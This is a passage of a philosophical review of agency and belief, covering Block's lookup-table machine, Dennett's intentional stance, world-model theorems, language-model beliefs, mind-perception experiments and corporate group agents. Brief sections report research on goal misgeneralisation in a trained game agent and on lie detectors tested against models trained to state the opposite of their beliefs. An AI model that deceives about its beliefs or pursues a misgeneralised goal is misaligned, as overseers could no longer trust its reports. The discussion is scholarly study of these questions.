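We could predict the machine's replies by asking what Aunt Bertha believes and wants. This would be far less work than searching the list, so by Dennett's test of the shorter description, her beliefs and desires are a real pattern in what the machine types. Dennett also can't say that someone else is doing the talking, as he could about the puppets that Martians operate by remote control. A two-way radio gives sensible replies only because somebody at the other end hears your questions, whereas Block's programmers finished their work before the conversation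 began.

Block accepts that a thinker could work differently from us. He would still call Martians intelligent if, after years of trading and arguing with them, we discovered that they draw inferences by quite different mechanisms from ours. He also accepts that people could build an intelligent machine by giving it general ways to learn and solve problems. He claims only that retrieving sensible replies from a list doesn't count as intelligence.

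*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not the process behind it. Block had already considered one way its behaviour might expose it, a question about this morning's news. The programmers could make the machine imitate someone who has been on a desert island for twenty-five years, and such a person can be intelligent without having heard the news.

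### Why nobody could build it

Even a short conversation has too many possible versions to list. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000 choices for the first word, 10,000 for the second, and so on. The number of strings of 100 words is therefore

10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store 10³²⁰ strings. Most of the strings are nonsense, but even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ were a sensible conversation, 10³⁰⁰ would remain.

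Block's own estimate for an hour of typing is much higher. He supposes there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and a conversation contains 100 of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The programmers could save space by storing a branching tree with a single reply to each thing you might say. Then only your fifty sentences would multiply the possibilities, but that still leaves (10¹⁵)⁵⁰, or 10⁷⁵⁰, branches.

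Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and a definition fails if something unintelligent could satisfy it, even if nobody could ever build such a thing. This seems right. If Dennett means that being a believer is just being predictable in a certain way, he can't dismiss the machine on the grounds that it wouldn't fit in the universe.

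But the impossibility of such a lookup table helps Dennett if he is making a claim about our world. He told his critics that a system must have a very complicated organisation to be as predictable as a person. The number of replies the table would need supports him, because anything that fits in a room and can talk sensibly for an hour must be doing something cleverer than looking up its replies. We can then infer a good deal about its insides from its behaviour. But successful prediction is then our evidence that something is an agent, as List thinks, rather than what makes it one.

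One could instead define intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that doesn't require an explosively growing amount of search. Block points out that this concedes his point, because it adds a condition about what happens inside the system. The condition is also hard to state. If a method only has to postpone this growth, some version of his machine might pass a short enough test. If it must avoid the growth altogether, humans might fail, since our brains may only postpone it too.

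"Psychologism and Behaviorism" (Block 1981) describes a machine that can converse for an hour by looking up its replies in a stored list, written to imitate Block's Aunt Bertha. Even someone who cares only about prediction has a reason to look inside this machine. After an hour the list runs out and the machine stops replying, even in the middle of an argument. We would not expect this if we predicted its behavior from Aunt Bertha's beliefs and desires.

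### Will it have the same goal tomorrow?

jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends Dennett's approach and denies that there is an observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. In a comment, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah mostly agreed with the essay as an account of what people mean by "agent". But he objected that it can't support the argument that AI might cause human extinction. According to that argument, a system with the wrong goal will do something new and disastrous once people put it to use. If "it has this goal" means only that the goal has helped us to predict the system so far, Shah asked, why should the predictions go on working in conditions it has never met?

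In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. The program reached the coin so reliably that an observer would have said it wanted the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end.

jbkjr replied that we can require the description to predict well in new conditions too. By that standard, the program never had the goal of getting the coin, since that description fails as soon as the coin moves. To find a description that will hold up, jbkjr added, we should try to match the actual causes of the behaviour, which means making assumptions about how the system works and what its training favours. In jbkjr's view these assumptions supplement the intentional stance without replacing it.

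The reply keeps the definition intact, but it doesn't give us the confidence Shah was asking for. An engineer might define a safe bridge as one that would stay up under any normal load, but she still has to inspect the steel because she can't test every load. Similarly, someone can define having a goal by how a system would behave and still need to know what is inside the system before predicting how it will behave in a new situation.

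A system's internal computation isn't always enough to make it an agent. A commenter in an online discussion of agency imagined a website that does the same computation as a thermostat's control unit. You type in the thermostat's state, and the site displays a heater setting. The site doesn't seem to be an agent, and the commenter thought this was because its inputs and outputs aren't connected to the room. Google Maps does much more planning than a thermostat, since it can find a way around a closed road, but it also only displays its results.

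This explains why the website *seems* less like an agent, but the missing wire to the heater can't be the whole difference. If the householder set the heater to whatever the screen shows, the room would stay just as warm. The householder and the site would together do what the thermostat did, and whether we call the site part of an agent depends on where we draw the boundary. A broken connection doesn't always stop something from being an agent, either. The completely paralysed patient can't affect anything in the room, but she may still be deciding what to think about.

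### What a capable agent must contain

We may be able to tell from a system's behaviour what information it has, even if we can't tell how it works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, we can recover a predictive model of its surroundings from its choices alone.

They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probability of each result of an action never changes. The agent sees the complete state, has at least two actions to choose from, and doesn't choose at random. It is given goals that may have several stages, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. For every goal with up to *n* stages, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

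In the proof, the agent chooses between bets. Suppose a robot is on an icy square, and its attempts to step forward succeed with probability 0.75. We tell it to try the step ten times, returning to the square after each attempt. It must first press either a red button, which commits it to at most 7 successes, or a blue one, which commits it to more than 7. The chance of more than 7 successes is 0.53, so a perfect robot presses blue. If we replace 7 with 8, the chance of more than 8 is only 0.24, so it presses red. From this switch alone, we can infer that the probability of a successful step is between about 0.74 and 0.84. With more attempts, we could narrow the range.

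If *P* is the true probability of some result and *P̂* is our estimate from the agent's choices, then

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the icy step, a perfect agent that can handle 101 stages lets us estimate the true value to within 0.061. An agent guaranteed only half the best possible chance of success lets us estimate it to within 0.087. If the second agent can handle 10,001 stages, the error falls below 0.009. So even an agent that often fails must have accurate information if it can pursue very long goals.

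Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell as they learned to achieve longer goals.

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that pursues only the immediate results of its actions. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work, and the researchers proved that we may learn nothing about the probabilities from its choices. A wall thermostat is even more limited, because it can't take on new goals. The same switching rule would work in a draughty room and a well-insulated one, so we can't learn from the rule how quickly the room loses heat.

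Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions. The result covers agents that can't see everything and agents that choose partly at random, although the latter must do more than half as well as the best possible agent. The agent also needs to handle only goals with two alternatives, instead of every goal of a given length.

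But Richens and colleagues say they have shown only that the information is in the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions. They haven't shown that the agent uses a model to plan, or that it knows anything. Their proof applies to any internal design, which matters for Block's argument. If programmers wrote a table of the best action for every instruction and every history, the table would contain a world model by this standard. We could recover the chance of slipping on the ice from it, just as we could from the robot. But the programmers would have put that information there, and a system using the table would still only be looking up its answers.

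### Beliefs that an observer supplies

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed to prove a similar result for much simpler systems, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the supposed model could be a rule that prescribes the same action in every state, which is hardly a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, also think the original theorem fails to establish this claim. They argue instead that an observer can always *interpret* a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, which change appropriately as it receives new information.

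Suppose a thermostat is either heating or resting, in a room that is always at 19, 20 or 21 degrees. Each minute the room warms by a degree if the thermostat is heating and cools by a degree if it is resting. The thermostat starts heating at 19, starts resting at 21, and stays in its current state at 20. If it starts in the right state, it heats only at 19 or 20 and rests only at 20 or 21. We can therefore interpret "heating" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20, and "resting" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21.

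These beliefs change as they should. Someone who knew that the room was at 19 or 20 and that the heater was on would expect it to be at 20 or 21 a minute later. If she then learned that it had reached 21, she would know the exact temperature. The thermostat instead goes into the resting state, which we interpret as the vaguer belief that the room is at 20 or 21. Virgo and colleagues allow this because a reasoner may forget details that she no longer needs. They prove that every system that can keep things within the range an observer has chosen can be interpreted in this way, whether it regulates the temperature of a room or of its own body.

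Even a doorstop can be interpreted as having beliefs. It has only one state, so we have to interpret it as always having the same belief, roughly that everything is in a condition where the door will stay open. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and see no reason to take it seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects. Her internal state changes with each clue, and so do the beliefs we ascribe to her. Virgo and colleagues don't yet have a measure of how far a system is from being trivial.

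The two theorems therefore support different claims about belief. Virgo and colleagues assume very little about a system, but the observer has to choose its boundary, its goal and the interpretation, and another observer could choose differently. Richens and colleagues assume that the system can do a great deal, which lets them recover facts about the actual environment that don't depend on how we interpret the system. Neither result would satisfy Dretske, who also requires that a state's meaning explain the system's behavior.

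### Is a language model a parrot?

Language models have made these questions practical. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called such a model a "stochastic parrot" because it puts words together based on how they co-occur in its training text, without reference to their meaning. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, counts Bender and her colleagues among the researchers who doubt that language models could have mental states even in principle.

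A language model can't be Block's machine. The largest models examined in *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) have about a trillion (10¹²) parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which is far too few to store a reply to each of 10⁴⁰⁰ strings. A model has to generalise from the text it was trained on. The parrot objection must therefore be that a model learns patterns in how people use words, whereas a believer would have to learn about the things the words describe.

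One argument that language models lack beliefs is that developers first train them only to predict the next word. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2025), answer that keeping track of what is true might be a good way to make those predictions. Similarly, natural selection favoured our ancestors for having surviving offspring, and they evolved beliefs because beliefs helped them do that. The comparison shows that training to predict words could produce beliefs, but not that it has.

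Some older evidence suggests that training a model to predict text can produce representations of things other than words. In a 2023 study cited in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They never showed it a board, but they could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity, the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered position. This is better evidence than good play alone because it shows that the representation affects what the model does.

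A representation of a board still might not be a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) considers a quick argument that models have beliefs because they know that Paris is the capital of France, and knowing something requires believing it. But anyone who doubts that a model has this belief will also doubt that it has the knowledge, since an atlas contains the same information and knows nothing. The paper then raises a more serious worry, that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas other kinds of representation may be judged by other standards. A model continuing a flat-earther's speech predicts correctly if it represents what he will say next, even though what he says is false.

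Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for finding a belief inside a model. Accuracy requires the internal state that marks statements as true to be generally right. Coherence requires that if it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it marks "Paris is not in France" as false. Uniformity requires it to work the same way across subjects, such as geography and cooking. Use requires the model to rely on it when producing answers. In earlier work on lie detectors, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes, which are simple programs trained to pick out true statements from a model's internal activity. The probes generalised badly, and just adding "not" to the statements could make them fail.

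Newer models haven't removed this difficulty. Cooney tested four lie detectors on 31 models, and all four worked better on more capable models when a prompt had told the model to lie. He then tried them on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, as judged from their written reasoning. The detectors that used internal activity or word probabilities did much worse. Only a detector that used the written reasoning still did well, scoring 0.82, where guessing would score 0.5. This was partly because Cooney had used the same kind of reasoning to judge what the models believed. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. That could be because the models have no settled beliefs, or because the detection methods are wrong.

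### Do its beliefs and preferences stay the same?

Someone who takes the predictive view doesn't have to find a belief inside a model. David Chalmers (2025) suggested the term "quasi-belief" for what a system has if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. We can then say that a model has quasi-beliefs without deciding whether it really believes anything. But the interpretation has to keep working when we ask about the same thing in different ways.

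Ascribing beliefs about matters of fact works better for larger models. *The MASK Benchmark* asks a model several related questions to check whether its answers are consistent, and larger models pass these checks more often. An atlas is consistent too, so consistency isn't enough for belief. But if a model named Paris as the capital of France in one answer and Lyon in the next, we would have little reason to ascribe either belief to it.

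A model's internal representations may be less stable than its answers. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that lie detectors can fail when models play a role, and cites a February 2026 paper on how dramatically a model's internal representations can change over a conversation. While a model plays a flat-earther, we can predict it very well by ascribing a flat-earther's beliefs to it. If we then ask it to plan a flight around the world, we can predict it equally well by ascribing the opposite beliefs. A person who did this would be acting, and we could explain both performances by what she believed throughout. It is less clear that a model has beliefs that persist across its roles.

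Ward gives two conditions for agency in AI systems, and regards them as essentially equivalent. It must be useful to describe the system in terms of beliefs and goals, and the system must adapt robustly, in a range of environments, to achieve coherent goals. A chess program seems to meet the first condition but not the second, since we can usefully describe it as wanting to win, but it can't do anything except play chess. Language models, by contrast, can take on almost any task, but may change what they do for no good reason. In a 2024 study that Ward cites, Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed only details of a prompt's format, such as spacing and punctuation, and found that the accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, varied by up to 76 percentage points.

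The evidence about preferences is more mixed than the evidence about factual beliefs, and comes from models that developers have since replaced. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had models choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that larger models were more consistent. If a larger model preferred one outcome to a second, and the second to a third, it rarely preferred the third to the first. But Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that models' answers to questions about cultural values were unstable when the questions were presented differently. If a model prefers an outcome only when it is listed first, we can predict its choice better from the order than from a supposed desire.

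## What experiments show about how people ascribe agency

Dennett's case for the predictive view relies partly on the claims that people readily treat things as having beliefs and desires, and that doing so makes people better at predicting what those things will do. Psychologists have plenty of evidence for the first claim but have seldom measured whether people's predictions become more accurate.

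### Triangles that fight

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed 34 female undergraduates a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a section that opens like a door. Heider and Simmel asked them only to write down what happened. One woman described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described the shapes as living things, usually people but in two cases birds. Nineteen of them told a connected story, such as one about two men fighting over a woman.

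All 33 participants said the triangles fought. They also said the shapes moved the door, never that the door moved the shapes, so they weren't treating everything that moved as an agent.

Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 women to interpret the movements as the actions of people, and 35 of them described the large triangle as aggressive or something similar. A third group of 44 saw the film played backwards, and all but two again described human actions. Their stories varied much more, and included a prisoner escaping his executioner and a man struggling against Fate. The answers from these two groups are weaker evidence of what people do spontaneously, because both groups were asked what kind of person each shape was.

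The experiment shows that movement is enough to make people talk about goals, even when nothing on the screen has a face or a body. But the shapes were pieces of cardboard that someone moved a little between exposures, so the stories were false if the women meant them literally. Heider and Simmel said they weren't investigating whether the answers were correct. They also used words like "chases" in their own summary of the film, because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated. So the film contains a real pattern by Dennett's test of the shorter description, even though the cardboard had no goals. A defender of the predictive view could say that the goals belonged to the film-makers, as the puppets' goals belonged to the Martians.

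It is also unclear how much people's stories have to do with belief. *Social and Perceptual Attributions Derived from Moving Shapes* compares people's labels for similar animations with models of emotion, interaction and mental states, and reports that the labels matched the emotion model best and the mental-state model least.

### Working out a goal

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tried to calculate which goals people would ascribe. They showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three possible destinations, A, B and C. They told them that each dot was a member of an intelligent alien species, stopped the animation partway, and asked how likely each destination was to be the dot's goal.

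Their model assumes that an alien usually takes an efficient route to its goal, and reasons backwards from the route using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, maze) ∝ P(actions | goal, maze) × P(goal | maze)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose a wall with a gap in the middle stands between the alien and two equally likely destinations, A at the top right and B at the bottom right. The alien would probably use the gap to reach B. If it would go over the top of the wall with probability 0.6 when heading for A, but only 0.3 when heading for B, then seeing it go over the top makes A twice as likely as B. These probabilities are invented, but the participants reasoned in much the same way. After the alien went over the top, they rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when its latest steps led equally toward both.

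In a second experiment, 16 people saw a longer part of each journey and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched an alien make up to four journeys and, after each one, judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. Baker and colleagues compared the answers with three versions of their model and with a simple rule that the alien's goal is whatever it has just moved toward. A correlation of 1 in the table would mean people's ratings rose and fell exactly in line with the model's.

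| Assumption about the alien | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Its goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It may have somewhere to visit on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Its goal is whatever it has just moved toward | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, so a high correlation there is weak evidence that people reason backwards from plans. The third experiment is better evidence. When people saw an alien make the same detour from several starting points, they expected it to make that detour again, and only the model that allowed for a stop on the way matched their answers closely.

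These results bear on the triangle that Orseau and colleagues classified as an agent only when they allowed agents to change goals. People seem to accept such changes, but they also look for a more stable explanation after seeing several journeys. The best-fitting models also allowed the alien some inefficient steps. This supports Stich's "soft line", on which we expect people to be roughly rational rather than perfectly rational.

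However, the participants already believed that the dots were intelligent, so the experiments don't show what makes people call something an agent in the first place. Research suggests that babies need very little to treat something as an agent. Baker and colleagues report that babies between six and twelve months old expect a moving shape to keep taking an efficient route to its goal when its surroundings change. György Gergely and colleagues explained this by supposing that babies connect the shape's movements with a goal and its surroundings, without ascribing any beliefs to it. If they are right, our earliest idea of an agent is closer to the broad definition than to the philosophers' standard conception.

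### Minds for unreliable machines

If people ascribe minds in order to predict things, they should do it more when something is hard to predict. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) tested this in a series of studies in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*. They first asked 49 students how often their computers gave them trouble and how far the computers seemed to have minds of their own. The two ratings correlated at 0.52. In a second group of 63 students, trouble correlated at 0.34 with how far the computer seemed to have beliefs and desires. These correlations might have other causes, since someone who knows little about computers may have more trouble with them and find them more mysterious.

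The next study varied only the description of the machine. Thirty-two people read about 30 gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels. Some read a predictable version, in which you can program Clocky either to run away or to jump on you when you press snooze. Others read an unpredictable version, which said only that it does one or the other. On a scale from 1 to 7 for having a mind, free will, emotions and so on, gadgets described as unpredictable averaged 2.02 and those described as predictable averaged 1.69.

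Waytz and colleagues had asked for literal answers, but both averages are close to "not at all". They then scanned the brains of 23 people rating similar gadgets. The unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in a region that other researchers have linked to thinking about people's minds. That region also responds to rewards and prediction errors, so the scans don't show that anyone really believed a gadget had a mind. Theriault and Young (2014) point out that we can take the intentional stance toward a car and say it has its own agenda while understanding that it may need a brain to have mental states.

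In another study, 55 visitors to a Chicago museum each put ten yes-or-no questions to a robot called Asimo. A computer gave the answers at random, in one of three proportions of yes to no. On a scale from 1 to 5, visitors gave Asimo an average mind rating of 1.26 when it said no eight times, 1.57 when it said yes eight times, and 1.87 when it gave five of each. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance, but the overall pattern fits the hypothesis.

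Visitors gave Asimo the highest ratings when its answers were evenly divided between yes and no, which doesn't fit the idea that people ascribe minds where doing so helps them predict behavior. A visitor who didn't know how those answers were produced could expect to predict them correctly only about half the time, whatever she believed about Asimo's desires. When the answers were mostly negative, she could have been right eight times in ten by always guessing no.

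### Understanding and the feeling of understanding

Waytz and colleagues also tested whether thinking of something as having a mind makes it seem more predictable. They showed 42 people videos of a puppy, a robot, Clocky and some moving shapes. They asked each person to think of two of these in human terms and the other two objectively, then to rate how well they understood each one and could predict what it would do. People gave ratings about a quarter of a standard deviation higher to the things they had thought of in human terms.

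Participants in this study did not have to predict anything, and Waytz and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perceived rather than actual efficacy. Someone who imagines that Clocky runs away because it dislikes mornings may feel that she understands it without knowing whether it will turn left or right. Waytz and colleagues suggest that the benefit could be real, because other researchers have found that people pay more attention to humanlike computer programs and find them more credible. But people who find a program more credible may also be more likely to believe it when it is wrong.

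They came closer to testing accuracy in a study of 63 people who watched six unfinished videos of a robot doing things such as putting dishes away. Some were paid a dollar for each correct prediction of what the robot would do next, and they rated its mind higher than the others did, at 2.20 against 1.65 on a scale from 1 to 7. But the others made no predictions, so we can't compare the two groups' accuracy. Baker and colleagues did ask everyone in their third experiment for a prediction, but they compared the answers with a model's. The alien in that experiment was fictional, so the predictions couldn't be checked against where it actually went next.

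A better test would have two groups predict the same machine in new situations, with one group thinking about what it wants and the other about the rules it follows. The first group might well do better with a chess computer and worse with a thermostat. None of these experiments made that comparison, so they provide almost no evidence that considering beliefs and wants makes us more accurate about gadgets and robots. They also give us no reason to doubt that we predict people well this way, as we do whenever we arrange to meet a friend.

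### Planning and feeling

Many people would say that a machine plans but deny that it feels anything. Gray, Gray and Wegner studied this difference in *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), using 2,399 online surveys. Respondents compared pairs drawn from 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. Each survey asked one question, such as which of the two was more able to feel pain.

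The ratings of 18 mental capacities fell into two groups, which the researchers called Experience (including hunger, pain and joy) and Agency (including self-control, planning and thought). Respondents rated God high on Agency and low on Experience. They thought characters with more Agency deserved more punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82), and they were more reluctant to harm characters with more Experience (0.85).

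The survey by Gray and colleagues is some evidence that people can think of an agent as having little conscious experience. But "Agency" in the survey is a label for a group of ratings, and it doesn't mean what philosophers mean by the word. The group includes morality and memory, which a bacterium could lack and still be an agent on the biological view. It excludes desire, which the causal view considers essential to agency, because the ratings for desire fell in the Experience group with consciousness. Respondents also only compared characters with each other, so a low rating doesn't mean that anyone thought God feels nothing. Kismet was the only machine included, so the survey is a poor guide to how people regard today's chatbots.

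Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people’s conceptions of mental life*, argued that it was premature to conclude that people divide the mind in two. Gray and colleagues may have found how people tell a dog from a robot, but not how people think mental capacities belong together. In four studies, Weisman and colleagues found three groups of capacities, which they called body, heart and mind. Each group contained aspects of both experience and agency. Tzelios, Williams and Bliss-Moreau, in *Expanding the Mind Club*, add that most earlier studies used too narrow a range of characters, and they extended the range to 40 characters.

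Companies are a useful test because they seem to make plans but have no body of their own. Knobe and Prinz (2008), in *Intuitions about consciousness*, found that people accept statements about what a company intends, but not about what it feels. Writing in Scientific American, Knobe gives "Acme Corporation is getting depressed" as an example of a sentence people rejected. Knobe and Prinz also described a chair that a sorceress had enchanted so that it could think, plan and complain. When asked whether it could feel happy or sad, people answered 5.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.8 for the company. So a thing doesn't have to look human for people to say it has feelings, although in this case the story had already told them that the chair had a mind.

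Sytsma and Machery (2008), in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, object that people may have been responding to differences in how companies and humans behave. A company can't cry or lie awake at night, so "depressed" may sound wrong even to someone who has never thought about consciousness. Knobe and Prinz also hadn't balanced the sentences they compared, and when later researchers balanced them, the difference between the two kinds of state disappeared. This is a serious problem for the claim that ordinary people separate intending from feeling.

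Ordinary people may not have the philosophers' idea of consciousness. Sytsma and Machery (2009), in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, asked philosophers and non-philosophers whether a simple robot could see red or feel pain, and the two groups answered very differently. Sytsma and Machery suggest that ordinary people connect experience with whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant. Other researchers reply that the answers reflect what people think about robots. Peressini (2014), in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, also finds limits to what we can learn by asking people about robots.

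### What ordinary opinion can show

Some claims about agency are partly claims about what words mean. If most people readily say that a company with no feelings intends to launch a product, that is evidence against the claim that "agent" simply means something conscious. Surveys can test whether people say this, provided the sentences are worded fairly and the respondents aren't all students at American universities, as many in these experiments were.

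Surveys can't show whether a company really intends anything. People may use "intends" as shorthand for what its directors have decided, or they may be mistaken. When most people called whales fish, a survey would have recorded that accurately, but it wouldn't have shown how whales breathe. Defenders of the predictive view can't rely on surveys either, because a popular description may predict nothing.

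Experiments can, however, show that some impressions of agency are poor evidence of it. If your computer seems to have a mind of its own mainly when it keeps crashing, the impression probably comes from your frustration. The computer might still have beliefs, but you would need some other reason to think so.

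## Corporations as agents

Puppets that Martians control remotely aren't agents, because the goals behind their movements belong to the Martians. Someone could argue that a company isn't an agent either, because the goals behind its actions belong to its directors. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit reply that a company can hold a view that most or even all of its directors reject.

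### What a group agent needs

List and Pettit set the same conditions for agency for a group as for a person. *Groups as fictional agents* (Moen, 2023) takes these conditions from their 2011 book. An agent must have states that represent its surroundings, states that motivate it by representing how it would like things to be, and the capacity to change its surroundings to get what it wants. The conditions don't require these states to be in one person's mind. A bakery company might have a board-approved sales forecast, a plan to open ten shops, and staff who sign leases and hire bakers. The forecast represents something because the staff rely on it and it can be wrong.

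Many groups don't meet these conditions. List and Pettit don't think people form a group agent merely by coordinating their actions, as two friends do when they carry a sofa. Pettit also accepts that talk of what the bond market wants is a metaphor. But Pettit (2023) counts companies, churches, political parties, trade unions and states as group agents.

In "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979), Peter French argues that a company can make decisions because it has an internal decision structure with two parts. One is a chart of who holds which position and who answers to whom. The other is a set of rules, including the company's established policies, for telling which decisions are the company's. French imagines three Gulf Oil executives deciding whether the company will join a uranium cartel. Their subordinates send them reports, they vote, and under the company's rules their vote is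 Gulf Oil's decision. Under the same rules, a vote by these executives on where to have lunch would not be a decision by Gulf Oil.

French then applies Davidson's theory of action. He says that when a decision carries out company policy, we can describe it as caused by a corporate desire and a corporate belief, so the company acted intentionally, even though the executives may have had quite different motives. But an action can fit a policy without happening because of it, just as Davidson's climber could have two reasons to let go of the rope and act on only one. If all three executives voted for the cartel because they had taken bribes, the policy may have had nothing to do with the result. French's argument works only if the policy made a difference, for example because the company's lawyers would have blocked any deal that didn't serve it.

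### The discursive dilemma

Suppose the bakery company has three directors, Ann, Ben and Cara. They agree to open a shop in a new town only if it has enough customers (*p*) and enough bakers to hire (*q*).

| | Enough customers (*p*) | Enough bakers (*q*) | Both (*p* and *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

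Each director's views are consistent. But if the company adopts the majority view on every question, it will accept that there are enough customers and that there are enough bakers, and deny that there are enough of both. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had noticed the same problem earlier in courts where several judges vote.

Other voting rules don't solve the problem. List and Pettit, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no procedure for turning members' judgments into a group's judgments can meet all of these conditions:

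- It works for every combination of judgments the members might submit, provided that each member's own judgments are complete and consistent.
- It gives every member's judgments equal weight.
- The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on what the members think of that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
- The group's judgments are complete and consistent.

The example of the three directors shows why. Two of them accept *p*, two accept *q*, and two accept that *p* and *q* are not both true. The second and third conditions require the procedure to treat these three propositions alike, so the company must accept all of them or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it must accept their opposites to have a complete set of views. It then also contradicts itself, because it holds that there aren't enough customers, that there aren't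 enough bakers, and that there are enough of both.

The same argument works for any larger odd number of directors. We can add directors in pairs, one who says yes to everything and one who says no to everything, and the three propositions will still have equal support. With an even number, suppose half the directors accept *p* and half reject it. The procedure must then treat *p* and its negation alike, but accepting both would be inconsistent and rejecting both would leave its views incomplete.

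A company therefore has to give up one of the conditions. It could let Ann decide everything, but her judgments would then count for more than the others'. It could require unanimity, but it would then have no view on any of the three questions. It could use the premise-based procedure, voting separately on whether there are enough customers and whether there are enough bakers, and accepting whatever follows from the results. It would then conclude that there are enough of both and open the shop, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. Or it could use the conclusion-based procedure, voting only on whether there are enough of both. It would then not open the shop, and would need another rule to decide whether customers or bakers are lacking.

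With a third requirement, such as an affordable rent, a company can even reach a conclusion that all its directors reject. Suppose Ann doubts only the rent, Ben only the supply of bakers and Cara only the number of customers. Each requirement gets two of the three votes, so under the premise-based procedure the company concludes that the town meets all three, though no director believes this.

Boards usually vote on what to do, not separately on each reason for doing it, but a company often has to stand by what it said earlier, and this can commit it to a conclusion that most of its directors reject. If the directors tell a bank in January that there are enough customers, and tell an employment agency in March that there are enough bakers, they can't easily tell a landlord in June that there are too few of one or the other. They have to withdraw one of their earlier statements or act on the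 conclusion that most of them reject.

### Are group agents fictions?

List and Pettit conclude that a company that keeps its views consistent has a mind of its own. Pettit's *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* (2014) defends this against three views that group agents are fictions. The first is that talk of what a company believes is a metaphor for what its members believe. The second, which Pettit attributes to Thomas Hobbes, is that a group's beliefs are those of whoever is authorised to speak for it, such as a ruler or the majority of a committee. The third is that treating groups as agents is a useful simplification, as when a scholar of international relations models two countries as players in a game.

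The discursive dilemma is a good reply to Hobbes, because a majority may not have a consistent set of views for the group to adopt. It also refutes the simplest version of the view that group agency is a metaphor, since a company can accept something that none of its members believes. Pettit relies on Dennett to argue that a group's agency isn't fictional if we can successfully interpret the group as an agent. This argument will persuade only people who already accept the predictive view.

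In *Do corporations have minds of their own?*, Ludwig (2017) explains corporate action without appealing to a corporate mind. He starts from things that have a function only because people collectively accept that they do, such as banknotes. Some institutional roles also depend on this acceptance, but their holders perform the function partly by acting intentionally. When a bakery company's manager signs a lease for a shop, her signature commits the company because everyone involved accepts that someone in her job can do this. The company has rented the shop, but only the manager and the people who instructed her intended anything.

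Companies often outlast everyone who worked for them, so some philosophers think a company's goals can't be the goals of its staff. On an account like Ludwig's, however, new people can take over the same roles. We can explain in the same way how England's football team has been playing Scotland's since 1872, without supposing that the team has a mind.

Ludwig's account also handles the discursive dilemma fairly well. When the bakery company "believes" that there are enough customers and bakers, Ann, Ben and Cara have each agreed to treat that as settled when they act for the company. Lawyers do something similar when they argue from a client's version of events that they privately doubt. The company's decision is still real. A banknote can buy bread even though it depends on people accepting it, and the company can likewise open a shop. Ludwig's account is therefore a better argument against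 corporate minds than against corporate actions.

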